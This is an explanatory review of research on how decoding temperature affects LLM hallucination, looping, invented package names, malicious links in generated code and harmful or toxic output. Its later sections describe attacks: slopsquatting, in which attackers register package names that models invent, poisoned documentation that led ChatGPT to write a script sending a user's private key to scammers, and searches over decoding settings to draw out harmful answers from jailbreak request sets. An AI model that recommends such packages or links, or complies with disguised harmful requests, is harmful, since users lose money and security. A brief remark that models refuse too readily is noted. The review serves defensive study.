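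Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require the model to count, add up or compare facts from several. The rest are trap questions, which ask about people or things that appear in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that the model answers anyway.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, on questions about documents totaling about 32,000 tokens. The test was repeated with 128,000 tokens for 26 of the models and with 200,000 for 11. Each ran eight times at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The table shows how many of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware type did best at temperature 0.

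| Measure | Best at $T=0$ | Best at 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Facts from one document | 42 | 48 |
| Facts from several documents | 51 | 39 |
| One-document facts and traps together | 49 | 41 |
| Fabrication (lowest rate) | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models, because a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of combinations. But that figure combines three higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would have the lowest rate in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, or 22 or 23. Temperature 0 had the lowest rate in 42, and the other three settings averaged 16 each. Unless one of those three accounts for nearly all of the remaining 48, temperature 0 had the lowest rate more often than any other setting.

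The combinations also overlap, since the same model can appear at three document lengths and on several kinds of hardware, so the 90 results are weaker evidence than results from 90 separate models would be.

### How large the differences were

For most models, temperature had little effect on accuracy. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points. The gap was larger for a few models, such as Llama 3.2 3B (8.8 points) and Llama 3.1 405B (7.9 points). The largest gaps were on questions that combine several documents, where one model's score varied by almost 12 points. Differences between models were much larger, with overall accuracy ranging from 25% to 97%.

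Roig reports two fabrication rates for each model, one at the settings with the best overall accuracy and one at the settings with the least fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, the two rates differ by less than one point for 28 of the 35 models. The largest difference is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B (53.0% versus 49.5%). Hardware may explain part of these differences, because Roig also picked the best machine for each figure. Choosing a temperature for accuracy therefore increases fabrication very little.

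Differences this small are hard to separate from noise. At temperature 0, Qwen3 235B-A22B fabricated answers to 24.0% of the traps on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware. That 2.4-point gap is larger than what most models gained from choosing a temperature to minimise fabrication.

DeepSeek V3.1 had a clearer trend on one type of hardware, where its fabrication rate rose from 6.4% at temperature 0 to 8.4% at higher settings. On the other type, the rate was 14.4% at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig suspects that this hardware ran an older version of the serving software. If so, a software update changed the fabrication rate about four times as much as temperature did.

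The choice of model mattered far more than the decoding settings. At 32,000 tokens, the lowest rate at any setting was 1.2% for GLM 4.5, about 25% for the median model and 78% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Document length could matter just as much. GLM 4.6's lowest rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000.

### Why the average can stay the same

At temperature 0, a model takes the most probable token each time, so every false answer it gives is a top-choice error. Roig compared seven models across hardware at 32,000 tokens and found fabrication rates from about 2% to 29% at this setting.

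Fabrication rates under greedy decoding hardly differed from those at higher temperatures. If fabrication came mainly from sampling unlikely tokens, greedy decoding would have brought the rates close to zero, so for many traps inventing an answer must have been the model's most likely response.

The average can also stay steady while individual answers change a lot. Suppose a test has two equal-sized groups of questions, and each question has one right and one wrong answer. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

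| Setting | Wrong in A | Wrong in B | Wrong overall | Two runs agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $T=0$ | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| $T=0.5$ | 6% | 94% | 50% | 89% |
| $T=1$ | 20% | 80% | 50% | 68% |

The overall error rate is 50% at every temperature, because each improvement in group A comes with an equal loss in group B. A real test is unlikely to balance so exactly, but partial cancelling could explain why average accuracy changes so little. The best temperature would then depend on the mix of questions, which differs between benchmarks and users.

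### Endless loops

Temperature had a much clearer effect on whether models finished their answers. Roig counted a response as a loop if it reached the maximum length without ending. Loops were rare when the documents totaled 32,000 tokens but more common when they were longer. The table shows the percentage of responses that looped in five of the ten most affected cases.

| Model and document length | $T=0$ | $T=0.4$ | $T=0.7$ | $T=1$ |
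| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

In eight of the ten cases, the rate fell with every increase in temperature. GLM 4.7 had the largest relative drop. It looped 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at 1.0, though its rate at temperature 0 was only 2.6%. Llama 3.1 8B had a much larger absolute drop, from one unfinished answer in seven at temperature 0 to one in fifty at 1.0.

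Roig attributes the endless loops to the same self-reinforcing repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. A loop is a failure to answer rather than a false statement, so a higher temperature can make a system more dependable without making its answers more truthful. Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. This makes sense for very long documents, but most models gain little from it at 32,000 tokens, where loops were rare.

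All of these results have limitations. Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI and developed the test, and no one has replicated the findings using a different test. The documents were all in English, and the study left out proprietary models such as Claude and Gemini. Generative AI produced the tables from the raw data, and human researchers reviewed them. The test did not include temperatures above 1 or between 0 and 0.4.

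### Confident errors

Roig's models had the relevant documents in front of them. In Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, models had to answer from memory. The researchers put 22,267 trivia and encyclopedia questions to five pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained version, using greedy decoding. They measured a model's confidence in an answer of $n$ tokens as the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities:

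$$\bar p=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

A wrong answer with $\bar p$ of at least 0.95 counted as a confident error. Each base model made between 38 and 104 of these, and each post-trained model made between 560 and 2,061. Two annotators checked 500 of the post-trained models' confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false. One model, for example, named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*.

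Huang and colleagues tested whether sampling would correct such mistakes. They took 1,000 confident errors from two post-trained models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and asked each question ten more times at several temperatures. The table gives the percentage of new answers that repeated the same wrong name and the percentage that were right.

| Temperature | Mistral, same error | Mistral, right | Qwen, same error | Qwen, right |
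| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 94.2 | 1.2 | 96.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.6 | 3.8 | 86.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 68.4 | 7.1 | 72.3 | 5.9 |
| 1.0 | 44.1 | 12.4 | 49.5 | 10.8 |

Raising the temperature reduced repeats of the original error much more than it increased correct answers. At $T=1$, Mistral repeated its first mistake in fewer than half of its answers, but most of the others were wrong in a new way or incoherent. Adding top-p at 0.9 to a temperature of 0.7 changed the share of each kind of answer by at most 0.6 percentage points.

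The models' logits help explain this. The logit of the right answer's first token was on average 9.8 below that of the leading wrong token in Mistral and 10.4 below in Qwen. At $T=1$, a gap of 9.8 makes the wrong token about 18,000 times as probable as the right one. At $T=2$, the wrong token is still about 130 times as probable, and thousands of other tokens have also gained probability.

The gap was smaller for well-known facts. On TriviaQA, a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts, the right token typically ranked fifth or sixth when the model was confidently wrong. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, its median rank was 16 in Qwen and 42 in Mistral. Sampling probably recovered right answers mostly on questions where the right token was close in probability to the top-ranked token.

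### The cost to answers that were already right

The resampling experiment used only questions that greedy decoding had answered wrongly, so a higher temperature could only improve the score. A fair comparison would also include questions that greedy decoding had answered correctly, because sampling can produce wrong answers to those.

In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, Mistral gave 1,366 confident wrong answers and 4,133 confident right ones. As a rough estimate, if sampling at $T=1$ corrects 12.4% of the wrong answers, it gains about 169 right answers. Making 4.1% of the right answers wrong would cancel that gain. For Qwen, which gave 1,768 confident wrong answers and 5,140 confident right ones, the break-even point is 3.7%.

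Losses of that size are quite possible. A five-token answer with a confidence of exactly 0.95 has a probability of $0.95^5$, or 77%, so plain sampling would produce something else 23% of the time. Some of the alternatives would be the same answer in other words, but if even one in six were wrong, that would cancel the gain.

The same calculation gives a reason to doubt the data. If confident errors had a probability of at least 77%, the models should have repeated them at $T=1$ more often than the 44% and 50% that Huang and colleagues report. Longer answers would explain some of the difference. The paper is also a preprint, and its accuracy figures are inconsistent. In one table, post-training lowers Mistral's overall accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but in another, accuracy rises on both sets of questions. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact percentages need checking.

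### Common misconceptions

Myths are another likely source of top-choice errors, because the false version may appear more often than the true one in a model's training data. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. *Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) used it to test three small models: Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini. The study varied the temperature and compared three kinds of prompt: the question alone, one with worked examples, and one that told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure.

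The wording of the prompt significantly affected the scores of all three models, while temperature had a comparatively minor effect. Prompts with examples had the highest average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with a reference answer. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" brought its answers closer to the reference in meaning but made them less precise. Kabakuş attributes the loss of precision to a tendency to refuse too readily.

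The weak effect of temperature is consistent with myths being top-choice errors, but the study scored answers by word overlap, which is a poor test of truth. Suppose the reference answer is "Bats are not blind". The false answer "Bats are blind" contains three of the reference's four words and has an F1 of 0.86, while the true answer "They can see" has an F1 of zero. The best average F1 in the study was only 0.19. Examples in a prompt can raise F1 by showing the model how to phrase its answers, so the result may reflect wording more than hallucination.

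### When temperature matters more

Warnings about high temperatures have stronger support above the range that these studies covered. In Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics tests, Mistral 7B's score without truncation fell to zero at $T=1.5$. Roig's tests stopped at $T=1.0$, so they don't show that higher temperatures are safe.

Nguyen and colleagues found a large drop even between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, where most of Roig's models changed little. The difference in tasks may explain much of this. A mathematics solution has many steps, and a badly chosen token in any of them can make the final answer wrong, whereas the name of a film director takes only a few tokens. Roig's largest temperature effects were also on questions that required several steps, such as finding all the relevant documents and adding up the figures in them. Long biographies and computer programs also give sampling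 many opportunities to introduce an error, and a single invented package name can cause trouble in a program.

Prompts that contain the answer probably reduce the effect of temperature. If the prompt includes "The contract ends on 4 May", the model can give that date a probability close to one, so sampling will rarely pick a different date. The same model may give a much lower probability to any one date when it has to recall the date from training.

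*LLM Probability Concentration* found that post-training also makes decoding settings matter less. Much of the older advice about temperature comes from experience with base models, which made more tail errors than current assistants do. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 therefore removes fewer tail errors from a current assistant's output.

The claim that low temperatures cause hallucination holds only where the model already favours the false answer. GPT-4 did so on Zhang and colleagues' questions about prime numbers, yet temperature hardly changed its error rate. Lamba and colleagues are right that greedy decoding can lock in a mistake, but the studies here don't suggest that raising the temperature is a good remedy.

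### Accuracy and consistency

Lowering the temperature reliably makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) state that a lower temperature can reduce variation between runs but cannot prevent hallucinations that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model. They don't test this claim, but it agrees with the measurements of confident errors.

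In Freeman and colleagues' work, a model that answered questions about building sensors interpreted abbreviations such as MAT, for "mixed air temperature", differently from one session to the next. Greedy decoding would probably make it choose the same interpretation for the same prompt almost every time, but if that interpretation is wrong, the model will consistently misread the sensor data. Freeman and colleagues instead added a glossary to the prompt, and an AI judge preferred the resulting answers in 77 of 100 trials. The judge was the same model that had written the answers, so this is only weak evidence that they were more accurate.

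Consistency is useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy. In the two-group example, greedy decoding makes errors only in group B, and the same questions fail every time. A developer can find those questions by testing and correct the answers, perhaps by adding a document to the prompt. At $T=1$, a question from group A gets a wrong answer only one time in five, so a developer who tries it once will probably miss the problem.

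Variation between answers can warn the user of a possible error. Pesaranghader and Li suggest asking the same question several times at a moderate temperature and keeping the most frequent answer. In their example, four of five runs give a company's profit margin as 18.5% and one gives 22%, so the system discards the 22%. This works well against tail errors, which seldom recur in the same form, but fails for top-choice errors, because the most frequent answer is then wrong.

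Huang and colleagues measured how well agreement between ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones when the model was highly confident. These were the hardest cases, since the researchers had excluded every answer in which the model showed much doubt. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Agreement between samples scored 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, barely better than guessing. On base models, a related measure based on the meanings of sampled answers scored 0.78.

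Developers also use temperature to correct a model's stated confidence without changing its answers. Pesaranghader and Li describe a forecasting model that is right 75% of the time when it assigns an answer a probability of 95%. Recalculating the probabilities at a temperature of 1.5 lowers that figure to 78%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so a system that always gives the top answer makes as many errors as before. The number of false statements falls only if the system also withholds answers below a threshold. A threshold of 80% would withhold all the answers originally rated at 95%, including the three quarters that were right.

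## Invented packages and malicious links in generated code

When a language model writes code, one wrong package name or web address can make the program download an attacker's software or send the attacker a password. The model may invent a package name that an attacker then registers, or reproduce the address of a real scam site from its training data. In several tests, higher temperatures produced more invented packages, but in one study they produced slightly fewer scam links.

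### How an invented package becomes real

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Python programmers get them mainly from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A single command downloads and installs a package by name, and the installation can run code on the user's computer.

If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the install command normally fails and the user loses a few minutes. But neither registry reviews a first upload, so almost anyone can claim an unused name. If an attacker has claimed the invented name, the command installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

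### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. They checked 2.23 million package recommendations against the registries and found that 19.7% named packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models.

They then varied the temperature for four of the models. In the two OpenAI models, the rate of invented packages rose only slightly between temperatures 0 and 1, then sharply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at temperature 2. The two open-source models accepted temperatures up to 5, and at the highest settings they named more invented packages than real ones. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which 50,000 very unlikely tokens came to hold most of the probability as the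 temperature rose above 1.

Strict truncation did not reduce the rate of invented packages. When Spracklen and colleagues tried top-p from 0.4 to 0.8, top-k from 5 to 15 and min-p from 0.1 to 0.3, the rate rose by 1.16% on average.

A second experiment suggests why. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% in none. A name with a probability of about 93% in each run has an even chance of appearing in all ten, and one with a probability of 7% has an even chance of never appearing. Many of the names were therefore nearly certain for their prompt, so truncation could not remove them, while many others were unlikely draws.

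Truncation should still have removed some of the unlikely names. It may have failed because a package name usually has several tokens, such as a word for the task, a hyphen and a common ending. Each token can be among the top five candidates at its step even if the whole name is improbable and belongs to no real package.

### Five models from 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. In the November 2026 version, which replaces the earlier figures, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). These rates are about a fifth lower than in earlier versions, mainly because Churilov had previously counted some correct Python code as wrong when it referred to a package by a name that differs from the one in the registry.

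These rates are close to the 2024 average for commercial models, but the two studies extracted package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked each model to list the packages needed, while Churilov took the names from install commands and import statements in the answers. The clearest change is in open models. DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.80% of the packages it named, far below the 2024 open-source average of 21.7%, though the open models in the earlier study were much smaller.

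The five models invented 2,282 different package names, and 104 of them appeared in every model's output. These shared names are under 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Five models from four companies would rarely arrive at the same non-existent name through unlikely draws, so most of the shared names were probably the models' top choices, or close to it. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and that all the companies collect the same pages. If so, the models copied some of the "invented" names from training data. Churilov used default settings and did not test other temperatures.

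Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, and one of these packages contained malware. Churilov does not assume that the other registrations were hostile, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

In April 2025, Spracklen told IT Brew that nobody had confirmed an attack of this kind ("Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations"). Churilov found malware under a package name that models invent, but this doesn't show that the attacker got the name from a model, or that anyone installed the package because it appeared in a model's output.

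### Greedy decoding compared with sampling

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, compared greedy decoding with sampling at $T=1$ with top-k set to 50. They asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. On average, the models invented 25.6% of the packages under greedy decoding and 29.7% under sampling. The table gives each model's percentage, averaged over the four languages.

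| Model | Sampling at $T=1$ | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.9 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 38.9 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6 | 30.6 |

The average combines large changes in both directions. Greedy decoding halved the rate for the smallest Qwen model but raised it by 13 points for the smallest DeepSeek model, which suggests that the DeepSeek model often ranks an invented name first.

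For each model in the last two rows, the rate in each of the four languages is the same under both settings, to one decimal place. The sampled rates varied between repeated runs, so the match is unlikely to be chance, and the two settings may not have differed in practice. Without these two models, the averages are 25.3% for greedy decoding and 30.7% for sampling.

Some of the improvement from greedy decoding may also come from shorter answers. Sampling produced more package names overall, and Djire and colleagues found that prompts that produced long lists of recommendations tended to have a higher share of invented packages. A user who needs only the first package on the list may gain less than average from greedy decoding.

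Djire and colleagues also found a common flaw in how researchers count invented packages. Python's standard library modules need no installation and so don't appear on PyPI. A test that checks names only against PyPI counts these modules as invented packages, which raised the Python rate by as much as 9.4 percentage points. The figures above exclude this error.

### A flat result in Rust

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) found no clear effect of temperature on how often models invent crates, which are packages for the programming language Rust. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and the researchers could not match 22.23% of the 48,494 crate references in that code to real crates.

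They then tested four models at several temperatures. The rates stayed between 16.2% and 26.1% and did not rise steadily with temperature. Across the five temperatures that all four models shared, temperature had no statistically significant effect ($F(4,12)=0.92$, $p=0.49$), but the choice of model did ($p=0.017$).

That test had only 20 data points, one for each model at each temperature, so it could easily have missed a small effect. But the rate for one Qwen model stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% at temperatures from 0 to 5, even though plain sampling at a temperature of 5 normally produces nonsense. This may be because the software truncated the distribution before applying the temperature, which would leave few tokens to sample from.

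The effect of temperature may also depend on the type of error. About 45% of the "invented" crates were real parts of Rust's standard library that the models had treated as separate crates. Without them, the rate would be about 12%. This confusion is a consistent misunderstanding of Rust, so a model that has it will probably make the same mistake at any moderate temperature.

The direct security risk is also lower than the 22% suggests, because mentioning a crate in Rust source code doesn't download it. The programmer must also list it in a separate file, so many of these errors would only stop the program from compiling.

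### When the user supplies the name

A user can also introduce a false package name, for example by asking for help with a package that another chatbot invented. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models programming requests that nobody could fulfil. The models noticed a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but when the name was fictional and correctly spelled, they wrote code for it 94% of the time.

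Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognising packages that don't exist. The largest, with 671 billion parameters, complied with all 22 requests for non-existent JavaScript or Rust packages. A response this consistent is probably the model's most likely one, in which case changing the decoding settings would help little. The prompts already contained the false names, so these figures don't measure how often models invent packages on their own.

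### The 2024 wallet theft

Scam links can reach a program by a different route, through fake documentation posted online. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency in November 2024 after asking for a script to buy tokens on a popular trading platform. The platform is legitimate but offers no official service that lets programs trade on it, and scammers had posted documentation for a fake one on several well-known developer sites.

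ChatGPT's script sent the user's private key, which gives full control of the money in his wallet, to the fake service. The script had errors at first, and he corrected it with ChatGPT over several rounds before it ran. Within 30 minutes, his wallet was empty. There was no official documentation on this narrow topic, so the fake pages could dominate it, like the malicious pages about the discontinued printer.

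### How often models write malicious links

Chen and colleagues tested whether this was an isolated case. They extracted the text of 28,570 pages from sites listed in databases of known scams and had language models turn it into ordinary-looking programming requests. Four models released in 2024 wrote code for about 265,000 of these requests, and three commercial detectors checked every link in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious link.

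The prompts read like normal requests from developers, but their topics came from scam pages, and some prompts named the scam site. The 4.24% figure is therefore an estimate for subjects that scammers target. The rate across all programming questions is probably much lower, because a typical question, such as how to sort a list, rarely needs a link in the answer.

Chen and colleagues also tested seven models from 2025 and report much higher rates, from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek V3.1. They chose the 1,377 prompts for this test because all four earlier models had responded to them with malicious links, which happened with only 1.2% of the original prompts. They describe the higher figures as stress-test rates and warn against treating them as estimates of everyday risk.

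Selecting prompts in this way exaggerates the failure rate even for a model used in the selection. By definition, GPT-4o had failed on all 1,377 prompts, but its failure rate was only 50% when it served as the baseline for a separate test of web search on the same prompts. Changes in the model or the detectors may explain some of the difference, but we should expect some drop anyway, because some prompts chosen for a single failure won't produce it again.

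Gemini 2.5 Pro had a low rate, but it refused 40% of the prompts. On the 637 prompts that all seven models answered with code, its rate was 22.3%, not significantly different from GPT-5's 25.6%.

Outsiders cannot search the training data for each link, so the best evidence that models reproduce malicious links from it comes from the 1,035 selected prompts that did not mention a scam site. Given these prompts, the 2025 models produced links to 1,853 malicious domains (a domain is the part of an address that identifies a site). The researchers' databases already listed 748 of them, and a model is very unlikely to produce hundreds of known scam domains by chance. The other 1,105 are less certain because, although the detectors flagged them, many of their links no longer worked when the researchers checked.

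### What a higher temperature did to malicious links

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiment at temperature 0, then repeated part of it at 0.8 with two OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of programs that contained a malicious link.

| Prompt writer | Code writer | $T=0$ | $T=0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 4.51 | 4.28 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 4.47 | 4.19 |
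| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 5.94 | 4.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 5.28 | 5.09 |

All four rates fell, but only one fell by much. For that pair, the malicious share of all links dropped from 17.60% to 13.59%. This change is larger than the one in the table because it is a share of links rather than programs, and most programs contained no links. In the other three pairs, the share of affected programs fell by 4% to 6% of its original value. The experiment therefore gives little reason to raise the temperature as a protection. It also suggests that most of these links are not tail errors, because greedy decoding did not make them rarer.

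### Why temperature may act differently on the two errors

None of these studies tested packages and links on the same models at the same temperatures, so any explanation is an inference. The simplest is that the two errors are defined differently. A package name is wrong if it is missing from a list of real packages, whereas a link is malicious if it matches a site that the detectors recognise. Random changes to a name tend to take it off whichever list it was on, which turns a real package into an invented one but a working scam address into one that leads nowhere.

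One hypothetical distribution illustrates both cases. Suppose a model gives one candidate a probability of 0.60, a second 0.25, and 150 others 0.001 each, and, for simplicity, that decoding picks a whole name or link at once. If the candidates are package names and only the first exists, greedy decoding never names an invented package, while sampling does so 28% of the time at $T=0.8$ and 40% at $T=1$. If the candidates are links and only the first is a scam, greedy decoding gives the scam link every time, while sampling gives it 72% of the time at $T=0.8$ and 60% at $T=1$.

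The effects reverse if an invented package or a legitimate site ranks first. A real set of prompts probably mixes these cases, which could explain why the malicious-link rate fell so little in three of the four pairs.

Results on model size are also consistent with the idea that scam links come from memory. In three model families that Djire and colleagues tested, the larger version invented far fewer packages. When Chen and colleagues gave their selected prompts to three sizes of Gemma 3, the smallest wrote malicious links for 34.9% of the prompts and the two larger ones for about 41%. A larger model may have memorized more real packages and more scam addresses. This evidence is weak, because the small Gemma model also wrote shorter programs with fewer links, and Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from size in Rust.

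Part of the contrast may come from how the links are scored. If a higher temperature changes one character in a scam address, the detectors will probably classify the new address as harmless. It may lead nowhere now, but anyone could register it later, as they could an invented package. The measured fall in malicious links could therefore overstate the gain in safety.

Checks against a list have a similar weakness. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to prevent invented packages during decoding, but a name counts as real once an attacker has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues make the same point about looking names up after the code is generated. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every link in generated code against scam detectors before the user sees it, which would catch known scam sites but could miss new ones.

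## Do decoding settings change the rate of toxic and dangerous answers?

Lowering the temperature makes harmful text rarer only when the model already gives harmless text a higher probability. For a base model, that depends mostly on the prompt. For a post-trained model, it also depends on how strongly the model tends to refuse, and the few published tests have given conflicting results on how much temperature matters. A model's average rate of harmful answers is also a poor guide to its rarest failures. A test of a thousand answers can miss failures that will almost certainly occur in a service that gives millions.

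### Toxicity in two older base models

*Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) compared decoding settings in GPT-2 Large and CTRL. Each model received 5,000 ordinary story prompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and the 5,000 most toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The models wrote up to 200 tokens for each prompt, and the Perspective API scored the new text for toxicity.

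With story prompts, a lower temperature reduced the average toxicity score. Raising top-p made little difference until it reached 0.9 in GPT-2 and 0.8 in CTRL, after which toxicity increased. Xu and colleagues concluded that toxic tokens were mostly in the least likely 10% or 20% of the distribution, which a lower top-p removes. With toxic openings, the trends reversed because insults and obscenities were among the most likely tokens. Favouring likely tokens made them more common, and beam search with many partial texts made the output much more toxic.

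The size of these effects is less clear. The table gives GPT-2's average toxicity scores for three top-k settings.

| Prompts | $k=10$ | $k=20$ | $k=40$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | 0.216 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
| Toxic openings | 0.492 | 0.480 | 0.470 |

Xu and colleagues write that a larger $k$ makes stories more toxic, but the toxicity scores don't rise between $k = 10$ and $k = 40$. Changing $k$ moved the score by less than 5% of its value, while changing the type of prompt more than doubled it.

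A sample of GPT-2's training text scored only 0.133. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 amplifies toxicity because its distribution is flatter than that of its training text, which makes toxic tokens in the tail more likely to be sampled. However, the gap was just as large at $k=10$, where decoding samples only from the ten most likely tokens, so the tail can't be the main explanation at that setting. The comparison is also between stories and general web pages, and fiction may contain more violence and swearing. Stories that people wrote for the same prompts would be a fairer baseline.

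### A measured bias that changes direction

Researchers also use toxicity scores to test whether a model's text is more toxic about some groups of people than others. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue openings from Wikipedia articles about women and men, usually 20 times each. They divided the average toxicity for women by the average for men, so a ratio above 1 meant that the text about women was more toxic on average.

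With default settings, the model appeared biased against women, with a ratio of 1.07 for 10-token continuations and 1.43 for 50-token ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 for 10-token continuations brought the ratio below 1, so the same model appeared biased against men. Greedy decoding gave disproportionately high ratios, but it produced only one text per opening, so chance had more effect on its results. Length may have mattered partly because the researchers scored each opening together with its continuation, and a shorter continuation has less influence on that score.

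The choice of scoring tool could matter even more. For 10-token continuations by GPT-3, a larger OpenAI model, switching tools reversed the apparent bias, but changing the temperature did not. One tool gave ratios of 1.83 at a temperature of 1.0 and 1.60 at 0.6, while the Perspective API gave 0.85 and 0.84.

Both 2022 studies are dated because they tested models that predate today's assistants. But their measurement problems still apply to any test that scores sampled text automatically.

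### Searching for the most harmful settings

Tests of post-trained models usually measure whether the model declines a harmful request. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 harmful programming requests, covering malware, copyright infringement and other unfair or dangerous uses, and gave them to 70 models.

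For ten of the models, the researchers then used an optimisation program to search for the settings that produced the most harmful answers, as a malicious user might. The program could change the temperature, top-p, top-k and the repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. An answer counted as harmful even if it came with a warning.

After ten rounds per model, the rate was still fluctuating around its first value. The best settings raised it slightly or not at all. Some of any increase may be noise, because the highest of ten noisy measurements will usually exceed the first even if the settings have no effect. Temperature had the most influence of the four settings, but the rate varied little overall. But ten rounds are too few to explore four settings thoroughly, so the program could have missed a harmful combination.

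The choice of model mattered far more than the decoding settings. Some of the 70 models rarely gave harmful information, while others, whose developers had trained them on data without refusals, seldom declined any request.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured how often models complied with requests but did not check whether the code worked, so a high temperature could have broken the programs without lowering the measured rate.

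### Reasoning models above a temperature of 0.8

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found a larger effect. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The share of requests that drew a harmful answer generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the strongest influence, especially on WildJailbreak, a set of requests that disguise their purpose. On that set, the rate rose steeply in both models above a temperature of 0.8. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures.

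Before this test, both models had received the researchers' own safety training, which teaches a model to decide, before it starts reasoning, whether to refuse. At a temperature of 0.6, the training had cut the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak, and from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongReject, a set of more direct requests. Refusal had therefore become the most likely response to most requests. Many of the remaining harmful answers probably came from sampling less likely responses, which happens more often at higher temperatures.

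This may explain why the two studies disagree. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose models for their different levels of harmfulness, and some of them already favoured a harmful answer to many requests. But the studies also used different requests and scoring methods, so the explanation is uncertain.

Reasoning had a much larger effect on the rate of harmful answers than any decoding setting Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested. Before the safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 70.9% of the StrongReject requests when it reasoned first and to 3.1% when the researchers turned reasoning off. (The 70.9% differs from the 66.0% above because a different AI judge scored this comparison.) Turning reasoning off also lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from 50.0% to 19.3%, so Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a safeguard.

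### The same request, 20 times

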